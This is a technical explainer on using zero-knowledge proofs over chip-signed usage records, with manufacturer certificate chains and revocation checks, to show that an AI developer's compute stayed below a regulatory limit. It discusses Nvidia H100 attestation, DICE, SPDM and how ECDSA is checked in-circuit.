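# Proving in zero knowledge that AI chip keys come from the manufacturer and have not been revoked

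## What does a zero-knowledge proof about signed compute records claim?

A zero-knowledge proof about signed compute records is a proposed way for an AI developer to show that its chips did less than a set amount of computation, without handing over the records. The chips are accelerators, processors built for AI workloads, such as Nvidia's data-centre GPUs. Each chip would count its own operations and sign the count with a secret key that never leaves the chip. The developer would add up the counts and produce a proof that the sum is below the limit. A regulator, treaty body or auditor could then check the proof without learning which chips the developer owns or how much computation each one did.

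Some AI rules depend on such totals. Regulators count the floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model and treat the sum as a rough sign of how capable the model may be. Each operation is a single addition or multiplication of numbers with a fractional part. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk once its training passes 10^25 operations. In the United States, executive order 14110 used a threshold of 10^26 until it was revoked in 2025. Both regimes relied on the developer's own report, according to *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026). Under the EU rule, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold (European Commission, *Article 52*). The provider also estimates its own total, either by tracking its GPUs or by calculating from the model's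 architecture, and keeps a record of the method (Mondaq, *European Commission issues guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*).

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the EU, the US and the UK all lacked an independent technical means of checking a reported compute total. Audits that could start within about a year would not fully close that gap. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, propose that auditors check a cloud provider's allocation logs, billing records and usage metrics, but concede that most of their methods require some trust in the exporter or chip owner, since either could falsify documents. If the chip signed the count, auditors would have to trust the hardware instead of the owner's bookkeeping.

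### The cryptographic parts

A usage record is a statement of how much computation one chip did in one reporting period. In its simplest form, it contains the chip's public key, the period, the number of operations and a signature.

A digital signature scheme gives the chip two matching keys. The chip signs messages with the private key, called the device key. Anyone with the public key can check that a signature matches its message, and the check fails if anyone changes even one digit of the count. Nobody can feasibly forge a signature without the private key. A valid signature shows that someone used the device key, but it doesn't prove that the chip did, because an attacker may have extracted the key.

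Anyone can generate a public key, so a key alone does not show which chip it belongs to. A public-key certificate is a short document, signed by another party, stating that the key belongs to a particular chip. The signer's key may have its own certificate, and following these signatures upward gives a certificate chain. An accelerator's chain runs through the manufacturer's intermediate certificates to the manufacturer's root key, whose public half the verifier has agreed in advance to accept.

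A hash function condenses data of any length into a short string, typically 256 bits, and finding two inputs with the same output is infeasible. A Merkle tree represents a whole list by a single hash, called the root. To compute the root, one hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, repeating until one value remains. Proving that an entry is in the list takes only the entry and one neighbouring hash per level, which is 15 hashes for a list of 20,000 chips.

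A commitment fixes a value without revealing it. The owner hashes the value together with a long random number and publishes the hash. The owner cannot later change the value, and readers cannot work it out from the hash. The random number is necessary because serial numbers and usage counts are easy to guess. Without it, a reader could hash every plausible serial number and look for a match.

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party, the prover, convince another, the verifier, that a statement is true without revealing anything else. If the statement is false, the prover has only a negligible chance of producing a proof that passes. In a proof about signed compute records, the keys, certificates, counts and signatures are private inputs, which stay with the prover, while the manufacturer's root key, the period and the limit are public inputs, which both sides see. The proof shows that the prover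 holds records that satisfy the stated conditions. It does not show that working chips produced those records, because anyone who has had access to the keys could have signed them.

These proof systems work with equations over a finite field, in which whole numbers wrap around to zero at a large prime. A designer therefore has to rewrite the statement as additions and multiplications in that field, and the resulting set of equations is called the circuit. For example, to show that a hidden number is below 2^73, the prover supplies 73 hidden values. For each value b, the equation b × (b − 1) = 0 forces b to be 0 or 1, and one more equation makes the values the binary digits of the number. Checking a signature or a hash inside the proof, or "in-circuit", also has to be written as equations in the field, and it takes many more of them.

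Writing a circuit by hand is slow, and mistakes are easy to miss. Designers can avoid most of this work by using a zkVM, a virtual machine that runs an ordinary program and outputs the result with a proof that the program ran correctly. The program's inputs can stay hidden. Proving takes longer than with a handwritten circuit, so zkVMs usually include precompiles, which are special circuits for frequent operations such as hashing.

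Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want to use a zkVM for the much more ambitious task of verifying the training computation itself. They hope to keep the trainer's overhead to a few percent by having an auditor challenge sampled steps. They cite an estimate that proving with existing methods would multiply the computation needed for training by roughly 5 × 10^5. A proof about usage records avoids this overhead by checking a few signatures and hashes per chip and trusting the hardware's count.

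### Why hide the chips?

An owner could give the signed records to the verifier, who would look up each serial number with the manufacturer, check it against the revocation list (the published list of certificates that nobody should trust any more) and add the counts in a spreadsheet. That would take less work than any proof and be easier to understand.

The objection is confidentiality, which matters more for some parts of a record than for others. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats declarations of how an owner uses its compute as highly sensitive, because in its scheme these contain model weights and algorithms. It treats declarations of which data centres the owner owns as less sensitive, and notes that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. Per-chip totals fall somewhere between. They contain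 no weights, but a rival who saw them every quarter could probably tell how large the developer's clusters are, when a big run started and stopped, and how well its software keeps the chips busy. Serial numbers make this worse, since they let a reader follow one chip from period to period and match it to sales records. The verifier is also a concern, because hardware monitoring meant for the largest models could be used to surveil people who use such hardware legitimately, as *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) warns.

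Because the proof hides the keys, a verifier cannot look up a chip's serial number. Every check that would have been a database query must instead happen inside the proof, which causes most of the technical difficulty.

### Compute accounting

A fleet's total compute does not directly show how much went into any one model. Compute accounting connects the two. Baker and colleagues define it as verifying how much compute a party used and that declared uses account for a high fraction of it. If little compute remains unexplained, a large secret run cannot have taken place on those chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes the test as whether enough compute is left over for a violation. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes hashing all traffic in and out of a cluster and re-running samples of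 the work, until the owner could have had neither the time nor the free machines for hidden work.

A threshold proof shows in zero knowledge that the sum of hidden usage records lies below (or above) a stated number. If all the chips together did T operations, no single training run on them used more than T. So if T is below the limit for a single run, no run on those chips exceeded it, and the verifier can establish this without knowing anything about the workloads.

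A total under the limit can rule out a forbidden run, but a total over it doesn't prove one, because the fleet may have spent its time on a dozen small models or on answering customers' queries. The owner would then need more detailed accounting. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) sketch a version in which the hardware issues receipts for every workload and combines them into a claim that none contributed to a forbidden run. Proving only the total also leaves other gaps. A run that spans two reporting periods could stay under the limit in each, so the period must be at least as long as any run that matters, or the proof must add several periods together. The total also covers only the chips that the owner enters, which is why Baker and colleagues treat the search for undeclared clusters as a separate task.

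The claim also depends on which operations the chip counts. Chips often recompute intermediate results during training to save memory, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of a run declared at 10^25 operations for which the hardware performed 1.5 × 10^25. A counter inside the chip would record the larger number. This makes a proof of staying below a limit conservative, but an honest owner uses up the allowance faster.

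The running example is an owner with 20,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, close to the peak of Nvidia's H100 in 16-bit arithmetic. The reporting period is 90 days and the limit is 10^26 operations. Avellar and Grunewald give the formula that cloud auditors would use: peak rate × utilisation × active seconds × number of accelerators.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Seconds in 90 days | 7.776 × 10^6 |
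| Most that one chip can do | 7.8 × 10^21 operations |
| Most that the fleet can do | 1.56 × 10^26 |
| Average per chip at 70% utilisation | 5.4 × 10^21 |
| Fleet total at 70% utilisation | 1.09 × 10^26 |
| Excess over the limit | 8.9 × 10^24 |

The fleet is about 9% over the limit. Had it run at 64% of its peak, the owner could have made an honest proof. The fleet in the example does nearly three times the operations used for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put at about 3.8 × 10^25 on 16,384 H100s. The example's 70% of peak is on the high side. Baker and colleagues say that training commonly reaches around 50% of peak counting only unique operations, but a hardware counter also includes recomputed ones.

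### The full statement

The public inputs are the manufacturer's accepted root key, a revocation list of a stated date, the reporting period, the number of records n, a cap C on what one chip can do in the period, and the limit L. In the example n is 20,000, C is 7.8 × 10^21 and L is 10^26. The prover claims to hold n usage records for the period such that:

1. a device key signed each record, and the signature is valid for that period and that count;
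2. a certificate chain links each device key to the accepted root;
3. no certificate in any of those chains is on the revocation list;
4. no device key appears twice;
5. each count lies between zero and C;
6. the counts add up to less than L.

Only the last line concerns the total, which is the quantity a regulator cares about. The other lines make that total meaningful. For example, the ban on counting a key twice matters even when the owner wants a small total, although a repeated record can only add to it. The verifier knows roughly how many chips the owner has and expects that many records. Without the ban, the owner could leave out a busy chip's record and submit a second copy of an idle chip's record in its place.

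In a proof that the total lies below a stated figure, the cap C stops a forger with a stolen key from signing a "count" that acts as a negative number and lowers the sum. This could otherwise happen because finite-field arithmetic wraps around, so a number just below the prime behaves like a negative number. The circuit therefore checks that both the count and C minus the count are small non-negative numbers, of at most 73 bits in the example. In a proof that the total lies above a stated figure, the cap limits exaggeration.

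The number n has to come from outside the proof, from sales records, a chip registry or inspections, because the six conditions don't reveal a chip that the owner never entered.

All of this has to hold against the prover, who owns the chips. In the outsourced computing that *State of the Art Report* (2023) surveys, a client sends work to a more powerful machine and wants assurance that the result is free from faults. A chip owner under a compute limit, however, may gain from a false result, and it has the hardware on its own premises for years. Baker and colleagues describe a prover who tries to show compliance, "perhaps falsely". Ordinary key management usually relies on the key's holder wanting to protect it. A bank guards its website's private key because theft would hurt the bank, whereas a chip owner would profit from extracting a device key from its own accelerator. Petrie and Aarne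 (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, set it as a design goal that nobody can falsify a device's claims with a stolen key, and they ask for an enclosure that at least shows signs of tampering.

### Do signed usage counters exist?

As far as published work shows, no manufacturer ships an accelerator that signs a count of its own operations for an outside party, and nobody has demonstrated a prototype. Ansari rates on-chip metering "requires R&D", the second-lowest grade on a four-point scale. That grade is for ideas that are technically plausible but lack a working prototype. The H100 has performance counters that track floating-point operations, but they were built for debugging and firmware interfaces can reach them, so Ansari considers them the weakest basis for metering against an owner who cheats.

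More robust designs have only been proposed. One would scatter some 10,000 small security blocks across a chip, each with a usage allowance that runs down as the chip computes, taking up under 1% of an H100's area. Petrie and colleagues would instead put the accelerator in a tamper-proof enclosure with a separate "guarantee processor", which would turn receipts that devices A, B and C contributed X, Y and Z operations into the single claim that the total was less than L. This is nearly the statement above, but the verifier would trust sealed hardware to add up the operations and hide the individual counts, whereas a zero-knowledge proof would do both mathematically. In both cases the verifier has to trust the signing keys.

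Ansari quotes an estimate of 18 months to 4 years to develop the feature and another 4 years until enough chips have it. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, who favour a route without new silicon, estimate that the whole cycle takes six to ten years. Baker and colleagues say on-chip verification still poses unsolved technical problems, and Reuel and colleagues list verifying compute workloads and tamper-resistant hardware among the field's open problems.

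Three existing approaches come close to producing a signed count of operations per chip, but none does. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype guarantee processor that measures a chip's power draw from outside, and two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, that use secure hardware to produce a credible record of how a developer trained a model. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) infers whether a GPU is busy with other work from how long it takes to solve cryptographic puzzles. Its experiments showed separable timings, but it does not yet give formal thresholds for each type of hardware.

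For the identity half of the statement, the keys and certificates that conditions 1 to 3 need already have a counterpart in products on the market. Nvidia and other designers sell accelerators with confidential computing, a hardware feature that includes attestation, in which the chip signs a statement about its own identity and state. The counts that the keys would sign have no such counterpart.

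## How is a chip's key tied to its manufacturer?

For conditions 1 to 3, each device key needs a certificate chain that ends at a root the verifier accepts. Nvidia already issues such chains through its Device Identity Services, which it describes as a public-key infrastructure (a root key plus the organisation and software that issue certificates under it). Before sending a GPU confidential data, cloud customers use the chains to check that it is a genuine Nvidia part running approved firmware (the low-level software that starts and controls a chip).

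### The chain of an H100

Nvidia leaves much of its confidential computing undocumented, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) set out to reconstruct it in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*. They ran an H100 in a server, intercepted the functions in Nvidia's driver and verification software that fetch certificates, and found a chain of five certificates.

| Certificate | Signer | Chips that share it | Where the verifier gets it |
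|---|---|---|---|
| Root | Itself | All models under this root | Its own stored copy |
| Model | Root key | One model | Driver |
| Provisioner | Model key | Those certified with one provisioning key | Driver |
| Device identity | Provisioner key | None | GPU |
| Attestation | Device identity key | None | GPU |

The driver also supplies a root certificate, but the verification software replaces it with a local copy. Otherwise an attacker who controlled the driver could supply their own root certificate and a chain of forged certificates beneath it. In the zero-knowledge version, the accepted root key is a public input for the same reason.

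The H100's model and provisioner certificates appear to do the same jobs as the family and provisioning certificates of other Nvidia products. For the security chip in a switch tray, the unit that connects the GPUs in a rack, Nvidia (2026) lists a root, a product-family key held at headquarters, and several intermediate keys for each provisioning facility, which are used to certify individual devices. For another switch tray, Nvidia publishes one family certificate and four provisioning certificates, each with a fingerprint so that anyone can check a copy.

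Only the device identity and attestation certificates are unique to one chip, so the example fleet of 20,000 chips has 40,000 chip-specific certificates. If all the chips are H100s, they share one root certificate, one model certificate and however many provisioner certificates Nvidia used. A proof can save a good deal of work by checking each shared certificate only once.

The model certificate also helps with condition 5, which caps each chip's count at C. The right cap depends on the model, since a newer GPU can do several times as many operations as an older one. A circuit that reads the model from the hidden chain could apply the matching cap to each record without revealing to the verifier which models the owner has.

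### How the firmware changes the key

Nvidia permanently burns the device identity key into fuses during manufacturing, and Gu and colleagues infer that only one security processor inside the GPU can read it. The attestation key, which signs the GPU's reports, depends on the firmware as well.

The general method is called DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine), a standard from the Trusted Computing Group, an industry body. The manufacturer gives each chip a random secret U. Whenever the chip starts, fixed code that nobody can replace hashes the first piece of firmware, F1, and computes

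c1 = H(U, H(F1)),

where H is a hash function. The chip then blocks access to U until the next restart and generates a key pair from c1. When F1 loads a second piece of firmware, F2, it computes c2 = H(c1, H(F2)) and generates another key pair from c2. The same secret and firmware always give the same keys. Changing one byte of F1 changes both pairs, while changing F2 changes only the later pair.

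An attacker who takes control of F2 can get c2 and the key made from it, but cannot compute c1 or U from them, because the hash is one-way. An attacker who reads U out of the chip can compute the chip's firmware-dependent keys for every firmware version, including versions Nvidia has not released yet.

Each layer signs a certificate for the next layer's key that includes a hash of the next layer's firmware. Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes this for the BlueField-3, a network processor with a six-level certificate chain. The first three certificates come with the device's software image, and Nvidia writes the fourth into protected memory during production. The device creates the last two each time it starts. Level five contains a SHA-384 hash of the hardware configuration and the first replaceable firmware, and level six contains a hash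 of the firmware that runs afterwards. The level-six key signs the device's reports.

The H100 has one firmware-dependent level instead of two. It mixes its fused secret with firmware measurements to derive the attestation key, and the device identity key signs the certificate. *EnclaveX* (2026) describes the process in much the same way.

A certificate chain can be valid even if the chip's firmware is unacceptable. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, the H100's security processor checks an RSA signature on the firmware before starting it, so an owner can't simply load their own. But an old version with a known vulnerability still has Nvidia's signature, and the device identity key would certify the resulting attestation key. Nvidia's *GPU Claims* explains that the verification software therefore compares the firmware hash in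 the certificate with the one in the GPU's report, and the GPU's measurements with values that Nvidia publishes. A circuit would need an equivalent check, with a list of approved firmware hashes as another public input.

Condition 4, which forbids the same device key from appearing twice, should apply to the device identity key, because firmware cannot change it. Attestation keys change with the firmware version. If chips signed usage records with them, an owner could run an idle chip on one firmware version for half the quarter and on another for the rest, and so obtain two keys with valid chains. It could then leave out a busy chip and still submit 20,000 records. An honest owner that updates its firmware during the quarter will also have two records per chip, so the circuit should add them together, apply the cap to their sum and count the chip once.

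### Which curve and hash?

Nvidia's documents consistently list ECDSA signatures on the P-384 elliptic curve with the SHA-384 hash function. Nvidia's *Switch System Attestation View* lists them for every component that produces attestations in the switch tray of a GB200 system. Nvidia (2025) lists the same algorithms for its networking devices.

The documentary evidence for the H100 is less direct. Nvidia's *API Documentation* for its certificate status service shows a certificate with a P-384 key and a SHA-384 signature, and the issuer's name contains GH100, the name of the H100's silicon. That certificate belongs to the branch for reference firmware values, not the branch that certifies GPUs. The GPU's own certificates very likely use the same curve and hash, but a circuit designer should confirm this by reading the certificate chain from a real H100.

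The choice of P-384 matters because its signatures take a lot of computation to check in-circuit. A public key and a signature each consist of two 384-bit numbers, while most proof systems work in much smaller fields.

### How the chip hands over its chain

The Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) is a standard for querying a hardware component for its identity and the firmware it is running. DMTF, another industry body, maintains it. The requester sends the query, and the component, called the responder, answers it. On the H100, Nvidia's driver is the requester and a control processor on the GPU is the responder.

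The two sides first agree on a protocol version and algorithms. The requester can then ask for short hashes, called digests, of the responder's certificate chains to see whether it already has a current copy. If not, it fetches the chain with the GET_CERTIFICATE command. A component can hold several chains in numbered slots, and Nvidia's chain is in slot 0.

Anyone could replay a copied certificate, so the requester next sends a CHALLENGE containing a nonce, a random number used once. The responder signs data that include the nonce, which shows that it can use the private key now. Finally, the requester sends GET_MEASUREMENTS and receives signed hashes of the firmware and configuration. *A UEFI System with SPDM to Protect Against Unauthorized Device Connections* (2026) explains that the protocol allows a requester to skip the challenge, but the specification discourages this.

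According to Nvidia, the H100's attestation report is an SPDM measurement response. Gu and colleagues found 64 records in it, each holding the hash of a measured component, followed by data that identify the driver and firmware. None of these is a count of operations. SPDM also allows raw values, and Nvidia's network devices use one measurement to report a 32-bit status word. The format could therefore hold an operation count, and a future counter might not need a new protocol.

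Software that delivers a chip's certificate chain may not check it. In Nvidia's *SPDM Object Module*, part of the open-source driver, the function for verifying the chain always returns "true". According to a comment in the code, the verifier is responsible for that check. Under a compute limit, the zero-knowledge circuit would do this check, using chains that the owner collects once.

### Revocation lists and status queries

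A certificate authority sometimes has to withdraw a certificate before it expires, for example because an attacker has stolen the key. It can announce this in a certificate revocation list, a signed file that gives each withdrawn certificate's serial number, the withdrawal date and often the reason. The file also states when the authority issued it and when the next one is due. An authority normally lists only certificates it issued itself, so checking a whole chain can require several lists.

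The Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) checks the status of one certificate at a time. In Nvidia's version, the query contains the certificate's serial number and hashes of the issuer's name and key. The signed reply is "good", "revoked" or "unknown", and the sample reply in Nvidia's documentation is valid for one day. The H100's verification software sends queries for the certificates in the chain, with a nonce to detect replayed replies.

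A revocation list is public, so anyone can see how many certificates the authority has withdrawn and when, but the authority cannot tell which certificate a reader is checking. OCSP does not let the public see the full set of revoked certificates, because serial numbers like the 64-bit one in Nvidia's sample query have too many possible values to try one by one. However, the service's operator learns which certificate someone is asking about, when, and from what network address. A developer that checked its whole fleet this way would give Nvidia a fairly good inventory of its active GPUs.

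Condition 3 depends on a published revocation list. In 2023, the index of Nvidia's device identity site included OCSP, a protocol for querying the status of specific certificates, but no revocation list (Nvidia, 2023). The verifier cannot send queries about chips whose identities are hidden, so either Nvidia would have to publish a list or the owner would have to use signed OCSP replies as inputs to the proof.

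### Intel's and AMD's chains

Server processors with confidential computing have similar chains. Intel's root key certifies an intermediate key, which certifies a Provisioning Certification Key for one processor at one patch level. That key certifies an attestation key, which signs the reports. The attestation key belongs to the quoting enclave, a small Intel program that runs in protected memory. Intel uses the smaller P-256 curve with SHA-256, so checking each signature in a proof takes less computation.

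AMD's root key certifies a signing key for each product family, and the family key certifies a key for one chip at one firmware version. The chip derives its key from an internal secret and the version numbers of its security firmware, so a firmware update changes the key, much as it does under DICE. AMD signs the certificates with RSA and the chip signs its reports with P-384, so a circuit for AMD chains would have to handle both signature schemes.

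Intel and AMD issue the certificate for each patch level, whereas the H100 creates its own attestation certificate. With all three, the verifier still has to decide which firmware versions to accept.

### Chains that the owner issues

A data-centre operator can also issue certificates for chips it has bought. The Open Compute Project, which publishes shared designs for data-centre hardware, is drafting a specification for this with contributors from AMD, Nvidia, Google and Broadcom. The device sends the operator a request containing the public key to be certified, signed with a key whose certificate chain the operator already trusts, normally the manufacturer's. The operator checks the request and installs a new certificate in another SPDM certificate slot on the device. Its systems can then check devices from different manufacturers against one root.

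The operator has to trust the manufacturer's chain only when it issues the certificate. If somebody steals the manufacturer's keys a year later, the operator can still recognise the devices it has already certified. When a chip arrives, the operator can also add a random value to it and certify a key derived from both that value and the factory secret. An attacker who copied the factory secret during shipping could not compute the new key.

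These benefits assume that the owner is honest. A chip owner under a compute limit could generate keys on a laptop and issue certificates for them, so a verifier should not accept a certificate chain that ends at the owner's root. The same mechanism would be more useful if the verifier issued the certificates. The draft allows a device to have several certificate issuers at once, so a regulator could inspect a chip, check Nvidia's certificate chain and install its own certificate.

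That plan would need hardware support, which varies. The BlueField-3 accepts customers' certificate chains in spare slots, but Nvidia (2026) says that its external roots of trust (security chips that sit beside other components) do not support third-party certificates. The draft still lacks details on installing certificates and leaves revocation out of scope.

It distinguishes revocation from what it calls deactivation. A firmware change deactivates the certificate for a firmware-dependent key, but the certificate works again if the owner restores the old version. An issuer that wants to withdraw a certificate permanently therefore has to revoke it.

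### What does a valid chain leave open?

A valid chain shows that someone with a provisioning key certified the device identity key. The verifier's inference that the key belongs to a genuine chip depends on how well Nvidia protects its signing keys and factories. Anyone who stole a provisioning key could certify keys for any number of nonexistent chips. States that signed a treaty would also have to trust a manufacturer based in one of them.

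The certificate chain also does not show that the key is still only inside the chip, since the certificates stay the same after someone copies the key. Nvidia's threat model for confidential computing excludes sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the package to probe its internal connections. Gu and colleagues consider these attacks difficult and likely to destroy the chip. That may reassure a cloud customer, but an owner with 20,000 GPUs could accept losing some while learning how to extract a key.

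Even if the key has never left the chip, the usage counter could be wrong. Attestation checks that firmware matches an approved version, but that version may have flaws. Gu and colleagues found that an H100 in confidential mode encrypted the contents of commands between the driver and the GPU but left most of their metadata exposed. Someone controlling the server could alter that metadata to reorder, repeat or drop commands. A usage counter would add new code and circuitry, and a flaw in either could make a genuine chip sign a false count.

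A certificate chain also doesn't show who has the chip or where it is. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out that Nvidia's attestation does not establish a GPU's physical location. A developer could therefore borrow signed records from another company's idle H100s and submit them in place of records from its own busy ones. The signatures and certificates would all be genuine, and the number of records would be correct. To catch this, the verifier would need a registry of who owns each chip.

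## How can a proof check the certificate chain without showing it?

The owner can keep its 20,000 certificate chains hidden by checking them itself and proving that every step succeeded. Nvidia's certificates are in the X.509 format, which web browsers also use for secure sites, so designers can borrow from several existing systems that check X.509 certificates inside a proof.

### Reading a certificate in-circuit

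An X.509 certificate consists of a body, the name of a signature algorithm and a signature. The body contains a serial number, the issuer's name, the certificate's validity dates, the subject's name, the subject's public key and a list of extensions. The issuer signs only the body. An encoding called DER represents each field as a type, a length and a value. Names and serial numbers vary in length, so the public key can start at a different byte in each certificate.

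An ordinary program finds the key in a certificate by reading each field's length and skipping ahead. A circuit is a fixed set of equations and cannot skip, so it would need equations for every place where the key might start. *Cinderella*, a 2016 system by Delignat-Lavaud, Fournet and colleagues, avoids this. Ordinary software outside the proof splits the certificate into fields, and the prover supplies them as private inputs. The circuit joins the fields with the fixed bytes, which come from a template, and hashes the result. A false field changes the hash, so the issuer's signature no longer matches. DER, the format certificates use, allows only one encoding of any given content, so the prover cannot split the same signed bytes into fields in a different way.

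Chips of the same model presumably share a certificate layout, so a designer would need about one template for each level of Nvidia's chain. If Nvidia changed the layout, the designer would have to write a new template and the verifier would have to accept a new circuit.

A zkVM makes this easier because the program can include an ordinary parser. *zk-X509* (Bak, 2026) uses an existing X.509 library in a system that lets people register on a blockchain by proving that they hold a certificate from a national authority. Bak estimates that parsing and other small tasks take about 100,000 cycles (steps of the virtual machine), under 1% of the total. Signatures account for nearly all the rest.

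### The signature equation

Here, an elliptic curve is a set of points with a rule for adding any two of them. Each point has two coordinates, both whole numbers modulo a prime p. Everyone who uses the curve P-384 starts from the same base point G. The multiples of G repeat every n steps, where n is a second prime. The issuer's private key is a number d, and its public key is the point Q = d·G, the sum of d copies of G.

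To sign a certificate body with hash e, the issuer picks a fresh random number k and computes the point R = k·G. It takes r, the first coordinate of R reduced modulo n, and computes s = (e + r·d)/k modulo n. The signature is the pair (r, s). Anyone who wants to check it computes

R = (e/s)·G + (r/s)·Q,

with the divisions modulo n, and accepts if the first coordinate of the result, reduced modulo n, equals r. The equation holds because e/s + (r/s)·d = (e + r·d)/s = k.

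This is difficult because it involves three kinds of arithmetic. The coordinates wrap around at p and the multipliers wrap around at n, which are both 384-bit primes for P-384. The proof system's own equations wrap around at a third prime, usually much smaller, which its designers chose to make proving fast. Cryptographers call the arithmetic modulo p and n "foreign" because the circuit has to imitate it using arithmetic modulo the third prime.

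Suppose the circuit has to multiply a by b modulo p. It first splits each number into words that are small enough for their products not to wrap around. Cinderella, which faced the same problem with RSA signatures, uses words of 120 bits, because the product of two such words has 240 bits and the proof system's prime leaves room for a few more. The prover supplies a quotient q and a remainder c, and the circuit checks that

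a × b = q × p + c

holds for ordinary whole numbers, one word at a time, with carries. A 384-bit number needs four 120-bit words, so a × b takes 16 word products. The circuit must also show that every word and carry is within its range, or the prover could use the wraparound to make a false equation hold. Checking q and c one bit at a time takes another 768 equations, and a lookup table takes fewer. That is the price of one multiplication. The point (r/s)·Q takes up to 384 doublings and many additions, each with roughly a dozen multiplications, so a signature needs several thousand of them.

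Division takes little more work than multiplication. To divide by s, the circuit takes a number w from the prover, checks that s × w = 1 modulo n, and multiplies by w.

### Dates, names and the right to issue

A certificate chain can be invalid even if every certificate in it has a valid signature. Software that checks website certificates has repeatedly accepted bad chains because it skipped some other test.

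The circuit takes a day t as a public input and checks that it falls within the validity period of every certificate. The verifier should choose t, for example the last day of the reporting period, because an owner who chose it could use an earlier date to make a chip with an expired certificate pass. In Bak's system, each proof includes its own public timestamp, and by default the blockchain program that verifies the proof rejects it if the timestamp is more than an hour old.

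The circuit checks that the issuer's name in each certificate equals the subject's name in the certificate above it. This adds little protection against forgery, since the signature already connects the two certificates. But a serial number is unique only within one issuer, so a later check against a revocation list needs the issuer as well as the serial number.

The third test matters most. It checks a flag in the certificate's basic constraints extension that indicates whether the certified key may sign other certificates. If the validator ignores this flag, anyone with an ordinary certificate can act as an issuer. Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues call this a "recurring & catastrophic bug" in web software.

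In a compute proof, the same bug would let someone with one stolen key invent any number of chips. The H100's attestation key is at the bottom of the chain and should sign only reports. An owner who extracted one could use it to sign certificates for chips that don't exist, and each would have an unbroken chain of valid signatures up to Nvidia's root. Checking the flag isn't enough, because the device identity key signs the attestation certificate, so its own certificate must allow it to issue others. A thief with that key could insert an extra level and certify false device identities beneath the real one. The circuit therefore also has to fix the number of levels and the role of the key at each level. Bak's protocol lists date and signature checks for each link but not the flag, so a version for chips would have to add checks for the flag and for the levels and key roles.

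Missing checks are more dangerous here than in a browser, where certificates are visible and somebody may eventually notice an odd one. The proof hides the certificates, so a chain with six levels looks the same to the verifier as a chain with five. The verifier also has to know which program the owner ran, since a proof only shows that a particular program finished without an error. Each program has its own verification key, a short value used to check its proofs. The verifier should compile the agreed source code, derive the key from it and reject proofs that don't match that key.

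### Hiding the root

After checking one link, the circuit repeats the steps for each certificate above it until it reaches the root. If the accepted root key is a public input, the verifier learns who made the chips. An owner with accelerators from several manufacturers may want to hide the mix.

Bak hides the root key with a Merkle tree. The verifier publishes the top hash of a tree built from every root key it accepts, and the circuit shows that the key at the end of the hidden chain is in that tree. For 16 authorities, this takes four hashes.

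The list limits how much this hides. Bak gives an example with Korean, Estonian and German identity certificates, in which 46 million of 67 million holders are German, so somebody who always guesses "German" is right 68% of the time. A list of chip manufacturers would be similarly lopsided if one company had sold most of the accelerators. The tree adds very little computation. Accepting several manufacturers adds more, mainly because the circuit needs the signature algorithms of each, and AMD's chains use RSA as well as P-384.

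### Systems that check hidden certificates

Cinderella's proofs are only 288 bytes long, but *Anastasia* (Yamamoto, Ozaki and colleagues, 2025) puts the time to generate one at hundreds of seconds, with gigabytes of parameters. It also cites a European standards report that gives up to nine minutes for complex policies and recommends generating proofs in advance. Another drawback for a treaty is that somebody has to generate secret random numbers to set up each circuit, and anyone who kept them could forge proofs indistinguishable from real ones. Several parties can share the setup so that forgery needs all of them to collude, but rival states would have to organise this again for each new circuit.

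Adam Langley's blog post *Zero-knowledge attestation* (ImperialViolet, 2019) describes a circuit he wrote for security keys, the small USB devices that people use to log in. The circuit proves that one of a set of approved manufacturer keys signed a message, without showing which. Langley used Bulletproofs, a proof system that needs no secret setup and can work over almost any elliptic curve. To reduce the work of checking signatures, he generated a new curve so that the proof's own arithmetic wrapped around at P-256's prime p, which meant that P-256 coordinates were no longer foreign to it.

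The circuit has 7,534 multiplications. Of these, 5,365 are for multiplying the hidden public key by a hidden number. Another 2,152 are for the single division r/s, because it is done modulo n while the circuit's own arithmetic is modulo p. Proving took 18 seconds and verifying took 13, but the code was unoptimised and Langley called the timings extremely pessimistic.

The circuit does no hashing because it handles only one level of signatures and the verifier already knows the message. Langley cites 25,400 multiplications for one SHA-256 hash in Bulletproofs, more than three times as many as his whole signature check uses. In Bak's zkVM, which has a precompile for SHA-256, all the hashing takes about 1% of the cycles. Whether hashes or signatures are the bottleneck therefore depends on the proof system.

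A scheme now known as ZKAttest removed the division. Cloudflare's *Introducing Zero-Knowledge Proofs for Private Web Attestation with Cross/Multi-Vendor Hardware* (2021) describes it. Multiplying the signature equation by s/r gives

(s/r)·R = (e/r)·G + Q.

If the prover publishes the point R, the verifier can compute r and (e/r)·G itself. The proof then only needs to show that a hidden number times R equals Q + (e/r)·G for a hidden key Q. A second proof shows that Q is on a public list of approved keys, which takes one multiplication per entry. Cloudflare generates such a proof in a few seconds and verifies it in a few hundred milliseconds.

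Neither shortcut works easily for chips. Langley's prover publishes s and Cloudflare's publishes R. Publishing either value is harmless if the signature is new, because the value looks random. But Nvidia's signature on a chip's certificate never changes, so anyone with a copy of the certificate could match the published value to the chip. Usage records get new signatures every period, but the owner would still have to hide the hash e. Otherwise a verifier who knew the chip's key could test guesses at the count.

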